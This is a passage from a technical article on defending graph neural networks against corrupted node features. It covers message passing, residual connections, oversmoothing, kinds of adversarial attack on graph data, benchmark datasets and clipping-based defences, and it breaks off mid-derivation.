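# Smoothing Node Features over Neighbours as a Defence for Graph Neural Networks

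## Graph neural networks and corrupted node data

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data whose items are connected, such as papers linked by citations, users linked by friendships, or accounts linked by payments. It predicts properties of an item from that item's own data and the data of the items around it. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (Bahi, 2026) describes GNNs as the default model class for relational data, used for tasks including recommendation, fraud detection, and traffic and weather forecasting.

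Node features are often wrong in places because of noise, missing entries or deliberate tampering. The features of a damaged node's neighbours can help correct it, because they provide evidence of what its own features should have been. Defences that use this evidence rely on smoothing, which means any operation that makes the features of connected nodes more alike. Smoothing can also spread errors from a damaged node to its sound neighbours.

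### Graphs, node features and node classification

A graph consists of nodes and the edges that link pairs of them. In a citation network, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. Each node also has a vector of numbers, called its node features. For a paper, the vector usually records which words from a fixed vocabulary occur in the text. Cora, a small citation network often used in this field, has 2,708 papers, a vocabulary of 1,433 words and seven subject classes.

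The feature matrix $X$ stores the node features, with one row per node and one column per feature. The adjacency matrix $A$ stores the links, with a 1 in row $i$, column $j$ if nodes $i$ and $j$ are linked, and a 0 otherwise. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, ignore the direction of citations, so a paper's neighbours are both the papers it cites and the papers that cite it.

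Node classification means inferring the class of every node when only some nodes have labels. In Kipf and Welling's test on Cora, the model receives the features of all the papers but the labels of only 20 per class, 140 in total, or about 5% of the network. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Graph Neural Networks* (Dai, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) calls this setting transductive because the test nodes are already in the graph during training. In the inductive setting, the test nodes are new to the trained model. The survey's example applications of node classification include detecting fraud in transaction networks and predicting protein functions.

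### One round of message passing

GNNs work by message passing. In one round, every node collects the vectors of its neighbours, merges them into a single vector (the aggregation step, usually an average), and combines the result with its own vector to form a new one. Dai and colleagues write round $k$ for a node $v$ with neighbours $N(v)$ as

$$h_v^{(k)} = \text{COMBINE}\Big(h_v^{(k-1)},\ \text{AGGREGATE}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N(v)\}\big)\Big),$$

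where $h_v^{(0)}$ is the node's original feature vector. The framework dates from *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry* (2017), which brought at least eight earlier models under one description, with a learned function for the messages and another for the update. The order of the neighbours makes no difference to the result. After two rounds a paper's vector contains information from its neighbours and from their neighbours, and each further round extends the reach by one link.

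The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling is the most common reference model in work on robustness. It performs one round for all nodes at once:

$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\, H^{(l)} W^{(l)}\big), \qquad \hat{A} = \tilde{D}^{-1/2}(A + I)\,\tilde{D}^{-1/2}.$$

The matrix $H^{(l)}$ holds the vectors of all nodes at layer $l$, starting from $H^{(0)} = X$. The identity matrix $I$ gives every node a self-loop, a link to itself, so that each node's average includes its own vector. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ contains each node's degree, which is its number of links, including the self-loop. $W^{(l)}$ is a weight matrix learned in training, and $\sigma$ is a simple non-linear function, such as replacing negative numbers with zero.

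Multiplying by the normalised adjacency matrix $\hat{A}$ replaces each node's vector with a weighted sum of its own vector and its neighbours' vectors. In the sum for node $i$, the vector of node $j$ has weight $1/\sqrt{d_i d_j}$, where $d_i$ and $d_j$ are the degrees of the two nodes, counting a link from each node to itself. For example, a paper with three neighbours has degree 4. A neighbour that also has degree 4 gets weight 1/4, while a neighbour with 99 links to other papers has degree 100 and gets weight $1/\sqrt{400}$, or 1/20. A hub therefore contributes less to each neighbour's new vector than a paper with few links does. If all the degrees are equal, the weights are equal too and the GCN takes a plain average.

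Neighbours contribute more to accuracy when labels are scarce. Kipf and Welling compared their two-layer GCN with a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which classifies each node from its own features and ignores links. With 20 labels per class, the GCN reached 81.5% accuracy on Cora against 55.1% for the MLP. On two other citation networks, the figures were 70.3% against 46.5% (Citeseer) and 79.0% against 71.4% (PubMed). Zhu, Heimann and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Homophily in Graph Neural Networks*, trained on 48% of the nodes instead, and the gap narrowed to 87.3% against 74.8% on Cora and 87.4% against 86.7% on PubMed. Edge attacks cannot affect a classifier that ignores links, so where labels are plentiful and features informative, giving up the graph can protect against them with little loss of accuracy.

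### What a residual connection adds

Many rounds of averaging make the vectors of connected nodes so similar that the classes become hard to distinguish, a problem known as oversmoothing. A residual connection counters this by feeding earlier information back in. Kipf and Welling added the previous layer's output $H^{(l)}$ to the new one, and found that GCNs of more than seven layers could be difficult to train without this connection. But the previous layer's vectors have already been averaged, so this version does not give the node's original data a fixed weight.

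The version that matters most for corrupted features goes back to the starting point every time. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Adaptive Residual*, write it as

$$X^{(k+1)} = (1-\alpha)\,\hat{A}X^{(k)} + \alpha X_{\text{in}},$$

where $X_{\text{in}}$ contains the vectors from before any aggregation and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.1$, each round takes 90% of its result from the neighbourhood and 10% from the original vector. APPNP, the model that introduced this form, first passes the raw features through a small MLP and then aggregates the output. As *Deep Graph Neural Networks via Posteriori-Sampling-based Node-Adaptive Residual Module* (2023) points out, every node then keeps at least a share $\alpha$ of its initial information, however many rounds follow. For a sound node this preserves what distinguishes it from its neighbours. If the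 original vector is corrupt, the corruption comes back in every round too, and Liu and colleagues found that residual connections made GNNs markedly more fragile on such nodes.

### A corrupted node or a corrupted neighbour

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, were the first to study adversarial attacks on GNNs that classify nodes with features. They noted that the links between nodes could make these GNNs either more or less robust. A prediction that draws on several nodes jointly might be harder to upset than one that draws on a single node, but a change at a single node might also spread to many others. They distinguished a direct attack, which alters the target node itself, from an influencer attack, which alters other nodes to change the prediction for the target. In their example of an influencer attack, a fraudster hijacks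 several accounts to change the classification of an account outside the fraudster's control.

The same division applies to accidental errors, and the two problems need different remedies. If a node's own features are wrong but its neighbours' features are correct, averaging over the neighbours can help because it dilutes the isolated error. Aggregation itself causes the harm when a correct node has a corrupt neighbour or a false link to an unrelated node.

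A small example with one feature per node shows the difference. Node $v$ has the true value 1.0, and its five neighbours have the values 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2. All six nodes have the same degree, so a GCN weights them equally.

- **Case A:** $v$'s own value becomes 10. The five neighbours keep their true values.
- **Case B:** $v$ keeps its true value of 1.0. The neighbour at 1.2 changes to 10.

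In both cases one of the six values is 10, and the average over all six is nearly the same. The cases differ in which node has the bad value, and the defender does not know this in advance. A false link from $v$ to an unrelated node whose genuine value is 10 would resemble case B, but with six neighbours instead of five.

### Kinds of corruption and attack

Feature corruption means that some nodes have wrong feature values. It can happen without an attacker. Liu and colleagues mention new social network users who have not completed their profiles, and noisy measurements in transport networks. Corruption is called a feature attack when someone deliberately sets wrong values to change a prediction, as when a spammer fills a profile with the vocabulary of ordinary users. An edge attack adds or deletes links and leaves the features unchanged, for instance by creating fake friendships between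 a spam account and respectable ones.

An attacker with unlimited changes could rewrite the whole graph, so studies impose a budget $\Delta$. Zügner and colleagues count changes to features and links together:

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i} |X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v} |A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta,$$

where $X'$ and $A'$ are the altered matrices. When all entries are 0 or 1, each altered word costs one unit and so does each altered link. A single unit says little about visibility or damage, though, since one false link brings in the whole feature vector of another node.

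Attacks also differ in their timing. Evasion takes place after training, when the model is fixed: a fraudster edits an account to slip past a detector that is already in service. Poisoning takes place before training: the fraudster plants false links in the records from which a bank will build its next detector. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, express both for edge attacks as a search for the altered graph that maximises the attacker's objective,

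$$\max_{A'}\ \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_{\theta^*}(A', X),\, y\big),$$

subject to the budget. Here $f$ is the model, $y$ the true labels and $\theta^*$ the trained parameters. In evasion, $\theta^*$ comes from training on the clean graph $A$. In poisoning it comes from training on $A'$, so each candidate change also alters the model under attack, which makes the search harder. Zügner and colleagues considered poisoning the more realistic threat in the transductive setting, because there the test nodes take part in training and any manipulation of them enters the training data.

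Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes on a stand-in model and then applies them to the real target. For example, someone who knows only that a website uses some kind of GNN could train an ordinary GCN on similar data and compute the changes on that. An adaptive attack targets the defended model directly and takes the defence into account. If a defence deletes links between nodes with dissimilar features, an adaptive attacker adds links only between nodes similar enough to avoid deletion.

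Mujkanovic and colleagues treat adaptive attacks as the proper test. Any successful attack puts an upper limit on a model's robustness, and stronger attacks give tighter limits. A defence that survives a transfer attack may have blocked only the narrow set of changes that the attacker found using a stand-in model. They concede that real adversaries seldom know everything about a system. Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) base most of their comparison in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* on that point. Their attackers have the training data and labels but must train a stand-in model. A good result in such a test is evidence only about poorly informed attackers.

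Research has concentrated on attacks that change links, so there is less evidence about attacks on node features. According to *Are LLM-Enhanced Graph Neural Networks Robust against Poisoning Attacks?* (2026), poisoning links has proved more effective than poisoning features. Of the seven prominent defences that Mujkanovic and colleagues examined, only one came from a paper that also discussed changes to features.

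### Homophily and the standard datasets

Repairing a node from its neighbours presupposes that the neighbours resemble it. Homophily is the tendency of links to join nodes of the same class, as when papers cite work from their own research area. Heterophily is the opposite tendency. Platonov, Diskin and colleagues (2023), in *A critical look at the evaluation of GNNs under heterophily*, give the example of fraudsters, who often transact with honest users. Zhu and colleagues measure homophily by the share of edges that connect nodes of the same class:

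$$h = \frac{|\{(u,v) \in E : y_u = y_v\}|}{|E|},$$

where $E$ is the set of edges and $y_u$ the class of node $u$. If 8 out of 10 links join nodes of the same class, $h$ is 0.8.

Seven datasets recur in tests of robustness and heterophily. The sizes and ratios below come from Zhu and colleagues, and the class counts for the citation networks come from Kipf and Welling.

| Dataset | Nodes | Number of nodes | Number of edges | Classes | $h$ |
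|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Cora | papers | 2,708 | 5,278 | 7 | 0.81 |
| Citeseer | papers | 3,327 | 4,676 | 6 | 0.74 |
| PubMed | papers | 19,717 | 44,327 | 3 | 0.80 |
| Texas | university web pages | 183 | 295 | 5 | 0.11 |
| Wisconsin | university web pages | 251 | 466 | 5 | 0.21 |
| Squirrel | Wikipedia articles | 5,201 | 198,493 | 5 | 0.22 |
| Chameleon | Wikipedia articles | 2,277 | 31,421 | 5 | 0.23 |

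Edge counts vary between publications. Kipf and Welling list 5,429 for Cora, and *Commute Graph Neural Networks* (2024) lists 217,073 for Squirrel and 36,101 for Chameleon.

Platonov and colleagues object that the ratio $h$ depends on the number of classes and their relative sizes, and they prefer an adjusted measure that subtracts the number of same-class links expected by chance. With five equally common classes, links formed without regard to class would give $h = 0.2$. Squirrel and Chameleon therefore look more like graphs in which a link reveals little about whether two nodes share a class than graphs in which nodes tend to link to nodes of other classes.

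The heterophilous datasets are also weaker evidence than the citation networks. A 20% test set from Texas holds only about 37 pages, so one changed prediction moves accuracy by almost three percentage points. One of the dataset's five classes has a single member. In Squirrel and Chameleon, the classes are bands of monthly page traffic, and Platonov and colleagues found large groups of nodes with identical traffic and identical neighbours, which they took to be duplicates. These make up 2,978 of Squirrel's 5,201 nodes and 1,387 of Chameleon's 2,277. Duplicates appear in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by matching neighbourhoods. GraphSAGE, a GNN that keeps a node's own vector separate from the aggregate, classified 74.9% of Chameleon's duplicates correctly but only 46.2% of the other nodes.

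Filtered versions with 2,223 and 890 nodes have been available since 2023, but *Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (2026) still describes the original splits as standard and reports the filtered results in a separate table. The duplicates are a particular problem for tests of feature corruption because their links alone can reveal the class. A model may therefore stay accurate on the unfiltered graphs even if it has not repaired the corrupted features.

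## Averaging over neighbours: what it removes and what it spreads

A GCN smooths its input even without an added defence. *Deeper Insights into Graph Convolutional Networks for Semi-Supervised Learning* (Li, Han and Wu, 2018) identifies the network's multiplication by $\hat{A}$ as a form of Laplacian smoothing, an older technique that replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and the values around it. In tests on Cora with 20 labels per class, this multiplication raised accuracy from 53.1% to 70.8% even with a single layer.

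### Aggregation as one step towards smoothness

Laplacian smoothing starts from a penalty on differences between linked nodes. Liu and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_1(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top (I-\hat{A})X\big) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{(i,j)\in E}\left\| \frac{X_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{X_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \right\|_2^2,$$

where $X_i$ is the vector of node $i$ and the degree $d_i$ again includes the self-loop. The matrix $I-\hat{A}$ is a normalised graph Laplacian. Each link adds the squared difference between the vectors at its two ends, after scaling each by the square root of its node's degree.

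Gradient descent reduces such a penalty by repeatedly subtracting a multiple of its gradient, which here is $(I-\hat{A})X$. One step of size 1 from the input $X_{\text{in}}$ gives

$$X_{\text{out}} = X_{\text{in}} - (I-\hat{A})X_{\text{in}} = \hat{A}X_{\text{in}}.$$

This is exactly the aggregation step of a GCN, before the weight matrix and the non-linear function are applied. The penalty does not depend on the true features, so a step that reduces it repairs a graph only if the true features change little between linked nodes. This condition often fails when linked nodes belong to different classes.

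### Why an isolated error has a high frequency

A low-pass filter for sound lets slow vibrations through and weakens fast ones. On a graph, frequency describes how sharply values change across links. NT and Maehara (2019), in *Revisiting Graph Neural Networks*, make this precise. The algebra is simplest for a plain average, $P = \tilde{D}^{-1}(A+I)$, which gives a node and each of its neighbours equal weight. Certain patterns of values $u$ keep their shape under averaging and change only in size:

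$$Pu = (1-\lambda)u.$$

The number $\lambda$ is the frequency of the pattern, and any set of node values is a sum of such patterns. A pattern with the same value at every node has frequency 0, so averaging does not change it. A pattern with frequency 0.9 shrinks to a tenth of its size in one round.

An error $e$ at a single node with $d$ neighbours creates a jump across that node's $d$ links and no others. The error is a mixture of many patterns, whose average frequency, weighted by their squared sizes, is $d/(d+1)$. With five neighbours, this average is 5/6, and the share of the error that stays at the node after one round of averaging is $1-5/6=1/6$. An error that affects a whole region equally has a low frequency, so averaging hardly changes it.

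Without self-loops, frequencies can reach 2, and a pattern with frequency 2 changes sign in every round without shrinking. For example, if a node has the value 10 and its neighbours all have the value 1 and no other links, the node and its neighbours swap values in every round. NT and Maehara proved that self-loops lower every nonzero frequency.

NT and Maehara also tested whether useful features have low frequencies. They rebuilt the features of Cora, Citeseer and PubMed from only the lowest-frequency patterns and trained a two-layer MLP on them. Accuracy tended to peak within the lowest fifth of the spectrum, and on Cora, adding higher frequencies only reduced it. The premise behind smoothing therefore holds well for citation networks.

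### What one round removes

Averaging a node with its $d$ neighbours divides an isolated error by $d+1$. It also divides the variance of noise by $d+1$ if every node has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$:

$$\text{remaining error} = \frac{e}{d+1}, \qquad \text{remaining variance} = \frac{\sigma^2}{d+1}.$$

The typical size of the noise is the square root of its variance, so it falls only by a factor of $\sqrt{d+1}$. With five neighbours, an isolated error shrinks to 17% of its original size, while noise present at every node shrinks to 41%.

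In case A, where only $v$'s own value is corrupt, one round gives

$$\frac{10+0.8+0.9+1.0+1.1+1.2}{6} = 2.5.$$

The error at $v$ falls by a factor of six, from 9 to 1.5. The reduction is smaller in the citation networks. A paper has 3.9 neighbours on average in Cora and 2.8 in Citeseer, so one round of averaging divides an isolated error by about five in Cora and about four in Citeseer.

*Revisiting Neighborhood Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks for Node Classification* (Ghogho, 2024) showed that equal weights are best when all neighbours share the node's class and the features within each class follow the same bell-shaped distribution. For a node with $d$ neighbours, averaging then keeps the class means the same and reduces the variance by a factor of $d+1$, so the classes overlap less. A GCN instead gives a neighbour more weight than the node's own vector when the neighbour has fewer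 links than the node. Ghogho considers this hard to justify for node classification.

### What the second round brings back

The error that leaves $v$ does not disappear, because $v$'s neighbours average over $v$ as well. Suppose that the five neighbours have no other links. Each then averages just two values, its own and $v$'s. The neighbour at 1.0 moves to $(1.0+10)/2 = 5.5$, and the other four end up between 5.4 and 5.6. In the second round, $v$ averages its own 2.5 with these five values and rises again:

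$$\frac{2.5+5.4+5.45+5.5+5.55+5.6}{6} = 5.0.$$

The outcome is better if the graph is large and has no short loops, and each neighbour has four more links, each to a different node with the value 1.0.

| Rounds | $v$, neighbours without other links | Neighbour at 1.0 | $v$, neighbours with four other links | Neighbour at 1.0 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10 | 1.0 | 10 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
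| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 4.17 | 4.5 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| Very many | 4.38 | 4.38 | close to 1.0 | close to 1.0 |

A neighbour with $d$ links takes on $1/(d+1)$ of a node's error, which is half if it has a single link. In the first graph, one round turns a single error of 9 at $v$ into an error of 1.5 at $v$ and 4.5 at each of its five neighbours, or 24 in total. A corrupt node therefore does most harm to neighbours with few other sources of information, which are also the least able to repair the error.

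In general, the fraction of an error that remains at its node after $k$ rounds equals the probability that a random walker is at its starting node after $k$ steps. At each step, staying put and moving to each neighbour are equally likely. For $v$ in the first graph, the probability is 1/6 after one step and rises to 4/9 after two, because a walker that has moved to a neighbour has an even chance of returning on the next step. The GCN's unequal weights would change the individual values in the table but leave the same errors at $v$, 1.5 and then 4.0.

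NT and Maehara used the same idea for noise at every node. In their bound on the total error after $k$ rounds, the noise term depends on the probability that a random walk is back at its starting node after $2k$ steps, which falls quickly if nodes have many links. A second term grows with $k$ because each round also blurs the true features, so the best number of rounds balances the two terms.

### Oversmoothing

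The last row of the table shows the result of repeated averaging. Li and colleagues proved that plain averaging drives all nodes in a connected part of the graph towards a single value. With the GCN's weights, the nodes' vectors become proportional to the square root of each node's degree. In both cases, a node's final vector no longer depends on where the node lies within that part of the graph. They illustrated this with the social network of a 34-member karate club that had split into two groups. An untrained GCN separated the groups fairly well after two layers but mixed them up from three layers on.

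Two processes run side by side, which explains why a little smoothing helps and a lot hurts. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *A Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Oversmoothing in Graph Neural Networks*, call them denoising, which draws nodes of one class together, and mixing, which draws different classes together. They analysed random graphs with two equally large classes, where two nodes have a link with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they do not. Each round multiplies the distance between the class averages by

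$$\frac{p-q}{p+q}.$$

If 80% of links join nodes of the same class, this factor is 0.6. The distance falls to 36% of its starting value after two rounds and to 8% after five.

Denoising is faster at first but soon runs out, because it depends on reaching new nodes, and in most real networks a few steps connect any two nodes. Wu and colleagues put the turning point at no more than the order of $\log N/\log\log N$ rounds for a graph with $N$ nodes, which grows very slowly. *Not too little, not too much* (2022) found a similar pattern in a different family of random graphs, where averaging shrinks noisy components of the features faster than meaningful ones before all the features collapse.

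Not every failure of a deep GNN comes from smoothing, however. A deep GCN also has a weight matrix to train in every layer. Wu and colleagues compared GNNs with and without these matrices on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. The two did equally well when shallow, but beyond ten layers the version with the matrices did much worse, although both averaged equally often. *The Oversmoothing Fallacy* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2025) goes further and argues that earlier work mistook vanishing gradients for oversmoothing. Gradients vanish when the training signal fades on its way back through many layers. The older view is widespread, and *Oversmoothing, Oversquashing, Heterophily, Long-Range, and more* (2025) lists 30 papers that attribute poor performance to oversmoothing. To isolate the effect of smoothing on corrupted features, a test has to add rounds of averaging without adding weights.

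### The residual connection and its price

APPNP is such a model. Klicpera, Bojchevski and Günnemann (2018), in *Predict then Propagate*, designed it so that averaging could reach far across the graph without extra weights to train. The share $\alpha$ of the starting vectors that returns in every round comes from personalised PageRank, in which a random walker jumps back to the starting node with probability $\alpha$ at every step. After many rounds the result is

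$$X^{(\infty)} = \alpha\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}(1-\alpha)^k\hat{A}^kX_{\text{in}}.$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, a node's own vector has a weight of 10%, the result of one round of averaging has 9%, the result of two rounds has 8.1%, and so on. The limit is different for every node, so the classes do not collapse into one. On Cora-ML, a citation network with 2,810 papers, APPNP reached 85.1% accuracy over 100 runs, against 83.4% for a tuned GCN.

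The residual connection also has a counterpart in the penalty. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *A Unified View on Graph Neural Networks as Graph Signal Denoising*, proved that APPNP approximately solves a denoising problem, which Liu and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}_2(X) = \frac{\alpha}{2(1-\alpha)}\|X-X_{\text{in}}\|_F^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\big(X^\top(I-\hat{A})X\big).$$

The new first term is the sum of squared differences between the output and the input, and a gradient step of size $1-\alpha$ reproduces the APPNP update. For $\alpha=0.1$, the first term has one ninth the weight of the second. A smaller $\alpha$ gives smoother output.

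This term keeps features close to their input values, whether those values are right or wrong. It preserves large errors especially strongly because it squares the change, so a correction of 9 incurs 81 times the penalty of a correction of 1. In a large, well-connected graph, plain averaging would eventually remove almost all of $v$'s error of 9, but with $\alpha=0.1$ an error of at least 0.9 always remains. In the small graph where the neighbours have no other links, $v$ settles at 4.81 instead of 4.38.

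Wu and colleagues found the same trade-off for ordinary noise. The residual connection slows mixing, but it also slows denoising. In their simulations with $\alpha=0.1$, APPNP did better than the plain GNN after many rounds, but on larger graphs and on graphs with stronger communities, its best accuracy was lower than the plain GNN's best, which came after few rounds.

### Corrupted nodes with and without a residual connection

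Liu and colleagues tested this trade-off on Cora, Citeseer and PubMed. They replaced the features of a random 10% of the nodes with standard Gaussian noise and measured accuracy separately on the corrupted and the normal nodes. They compared GCN, APPNP and GCNII, a deep variant of the GCN that feeds the initial vectors back in at every layer. They ran each model with and without residual connections, at up to 16 layers, on ten random choices of the corrupted nodes. For APPNP, they kept the MLP at two layers and increased only the number of averaging rounds.

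Without residual connections, adding layers raised accuracy on corrupted nodes considerably before lowering it. Accuracy on normal nodes began to fall much earlier, beyond two layers for GCN and GCNII and beyond ten for APPNP. With residual connections, accuracy on normal nodes kept rising with depth in APPNP and GCNII, while accuracy on corrupted nodes rose only slightly and then fell. Accuracy on normal nodes did not keep rising in GCN, which Liu and colleagues attribute to an unsuitable form of residual connection.

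The APPNP results are the clearest evidence about smoothing, because its extra rounds of averaging add no weights. The other two models may decline early partly because deep networks are hard to train.

The corruption in this experiment was also severe. *Rethinking GNNs and Missing Features* (Ferrini, Lachi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 98.7% of the entries in Cora's feature matrix are zero. A typical paper therefore contains about 18 words from the vocabulary, and its binary vector has a length of about 4. A vector of 1,433 standard Gaussian numbers has a length of about 38. Averaging it over five nodes still leaves noise of length 8, twice the length of a genuine vector, which helps explain why corrupted nodes needed several rounds.

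No single value of $\alpha$ suits both groups of nodes. Liu and colleagues therefore developed AirGNN, which sets the strength of the residual connection separately for each node.

### Random noise and missing values

*Graph Hopfield Networks* (Rao, Wa and Athavale, 2026) compares two kinds of random corruption on Amazon Photo, a graph of about 7,650 products that links those customers often buy together. One test adds noise to the features and the other masks them by setting values to zero. The paper's model combines Laplacian smoothing with a memory, so each round pulls a node's vector towards its neighbours and towards learned patterns that resemble it. The table gives accuracy in per cent at 50% corruption.

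| Model | Clean | Noise | Masking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MLP (no links) | 88.5 | 86.6 | 70.7 |
| GCN | 89.7 | 89.7 | 81.2 |
| GAT (learned weights for neighbours) | 92.2 | 92.2 | 81.4 |
| GraphSAGE | 93.9 | 93.6 | 73.3 |
| APPNP | 92.2 | 91.8 | 65.0 |
| GIN (sums neighbours' vectors) | 92.6 | 92.6 | 91.1 |
| Graph Hopfield, without memory | 94.4 | 94.2 | 86.9 |
| Graph Hopfield, hierarchical memory | 94.2 | 93.9 | 91.9 |

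Noise barely affected any of the GNNs, while under masking APPNP lost 27 percentage points and the GCN lost 8.5. Part of this difference arises because masking was the stronger corruption. The MLP, which cannot use neighbours, lost 17.8 points under masking but only 1.9 under noise, so noise did little damage for smoothing to repair.

Averaging also reduces the error from added noise more than the error from masking. Added noise is as likely to raise a value as to lower it, so errors at different nodes tend to cancel. A product in Amazon Photo has about 31 neighbours on average, and averaging 32 independent errors (its own and its neighbours') reduces their typical size by a factor of 5.7. Masking only moves values towards zero. If ten nodes have the true value 1 and masking blanks five of them, their average is 0.5, and including more nodes with half their values masked brings it no closer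 to 1. In frequency terms, masking everywhere adds a low-frequency error, which a low-pass filter lets through.

The order of operations may explain why APPNP did worse than even the MLP. A GCN averages the features before its first weight matrix, so a product can regain a missing feature from neighbours that still have it. APPNP first classifies each product from its own incomplete features and then averages these predictions. If missing values push many of them towards the same wrong class, averaging reinforces the mistake, and the residual connection adds each product's initial faulty prediction back in every round.

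GIN's resistance is harder to explain. Its sums vary widely with the number of neighbours, so training may have made it tolerant of vectors that are too small. The trade-off was that GIN lost 10% to 17% of its accuracy when half the links in the three citation networks were deleted, while the GCN lost 2% to 6%. The memory in the Hopfield model added 5 points under masking but nothing under noise. A version with a simpler memory reached 90.6% with half the features masked, but only 67.9% with 70% masked.

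Masking is not always the more harmful of the two. Ferrini and colleagues found that existing GNN methods performed well on the usual sparse benchmarks until more than 90% of the entries were missing. Most entries in these benchmarks are already zero, so masking usually replaces a zero with a zero. They also proved an upper limit on the information lost, and this limit shrinks as features become sparser. But the limit is very loose. On Cora, it exceeds all the information in the labels once about 2% of entries are missing, so the experiments are stronger evidence. Methods that had looked robust failed on datasets with few, dense features, such as physical measurements.

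*DHG-Bench* (2025) tested neural networks for hypergraphs, in which one link can join more than two nodes, and found noise more harmful than masking at equal levels. Accuracy fell steeply with the first increases in noise and then levelled off, whereas masking did little damage at low rates but a great deal at high ones. By contrast, *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) added strong Gaussian noise to text-based features on four datasets and found many standard GNNs comparatively stable.

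Random errors also don't always cancel out the way Gaussian noise does. *How do Probabilistic Graphical Models and Graph Neural Networks Look at Network Data?* (2025) describes a test that scrambled the features of half or all of the nodes. GNNs lost more accuracy than probabilistic graphical models, which rely less on node features. GAT was among the most sensitive, especially on datasets with few features per node, possibly because it also uses the scrambled features to weight neighbours.

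## Clipping a node's features to stay near its neighbours' average

With APPNP's residual connection, a larger error in a node's features leaves a larger error after smoothing. Clipping instead limits how far the features can be from the neighbours' average. It leaves them unchanged within a fixed distance and moves them back to that distance if they are farther away.

### Clipping whole vectors and single features

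The rule has three steps. Compute a centre $c_i$ for node $i$, usually the average of its neighbours' vectors. Measure the distance from the node's own vector $x_i$ to that centre. If the distance is greater than the clipping radius $r$, move the node's vector straight towards the centre until it is exactly $r$ away. As a formula,

$$x_i' = c_i + \text{clip}(x_i-c_i,\ r), \qquad \text{clip}(z, r) = \min\!\left(1, \frac{r}{\|z\|_2}\right) z.$$

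In case A, where $v$ has the corrupt value 10 and its neighbours average 1.0, a radius of 0.5 moves $v$ to 1.5. A node at 1.3 would not move. A radius of zero replaces every node's value with its neighbours' average, and a very large radius changes nothing.

The same idea works for one feature at a time, and the usual centre is then the median. For feature $j$, let $m_j$ be the median of the neighbours' values and $s_j$ a measure of their spread:

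$$s_j = 1.4826 \times \text{median}_u\,|x_{uj}-m_j|, \qquad x_{ij}' = \min\big(\max(x_{ij},\ m_j - t s_j),\ m_j + t s_j\big).$$

The median of the distances from $m_j$ is the median absolute deviation (MAD). The factor 1.4826 makes it match the standard deviation when the data follow a bell curve. The threshold $t$ is often about 3. In case A, the median is 1.0, the MAD is 0.1 and $s_j$ is 0.148. With $t=3$, the permitted range runs from 0.56 to 1.44, so $v$ moves from 10 to 1.44. The Hampel filter in signal processing uses the same test but replaces an outlying value with the median.

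The per-feature rule suits dense measurements better than word lists. If fewer than half of a paper's neighbours contain a word, both the median and the MAD for that word are zero. The only permitted value is then 0, so the rule deletes the word from the paper whether or not it belongs there. Except in ties, clipping binary features this way is a majority vote among the neighbours, whatever the value of $t$. In Cora, where almost 99% of the entries are zero, the rule would remove most of the words that distinguish a paper from its neighbours.

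The two versions also fail on different errors. If an attacker raises each of Cora's 1,433 features by 0.1, no feature looks unusual, but the whole vector moves by $0.1\sqrt{1433}$, or 3.8. A vector rule with a radius of 0.5 would catch this. If one feature is wrong by 9 and the others are correct, the same rule divides the whole deviation by 18, including the genuine differences in the other features.

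An extreme neighbour can also shift the centre of the permitted range. In case B, $v$ is correct at 1.0 but one neighbour has the value 10, so the neighbours' average is 2.76 and a radius of 0.5 pulls $v$ up to 2.26. With the median and the MAD, the permitted range is the same as in case A and $v$ does not move. *Algorithms for Spatial Outlier Detection* (Lu, Chen and Kou, 2003) describes this problem for data on maps. A standard method that compares each US county with the average of its neighbours wrongly flagged Ventura County's population of about 771,000 as abnormal, because neighbouring Los Angeles County had 9.6 million people. The paper offers two remedies. One uses the median as the centre. The other replaces the most extreme value with its neighbours' average and recalculates every comparison that involved it before looking for the next outlier.

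### Clipping the neighbours instead

Clipping can also protect a sound node from a corrupt neighbour, if the node's own vector serves as the centre. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022), in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via ClippedGossip*, used this for computers that train a model together and exchange parameters only with their neighbours in a network. Some of the computers may be Byzantine, which means that they can send arbitrary false values. Each honest computer $i$ updates its parameters by

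$$x_i^{t+1} = \sum_j W_{ij}\big(x_i^t + \text{clip}(x_j^t-x_i^t,\ \tau_i)\big),$$

where the weights $W_{ij}$ add up to 1 and $\tau_i$ is the radius. A neighbour can therefore pull the average by no more than its weight times $\tau_i$.

In case A, suppose the neighbour at 1.0 has no link except the one to $v$. Plain averaging would move it to 5.5, but clipping with a radius of 0.5 moves it only to 1.25. The corrupt node barely improves, from 10 to 9.58, because the rule clips its five sound neighbours as though they were outliers. The rule therefore suits a node whose own data are reliable. Repairing a node whose own data are wrong requires centring the clipping on a value taken from its neighbours.

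### From a squared to an unsquared penalty

AirGNN takes its centre from the neighbours, although Liu and colleagues arrived at it by a different route. They began with the denoising problem behind APPNP, whose squared penalty resists large corrections most. They replaced that penalty with the plain distance between output and input, added up over the nodes:

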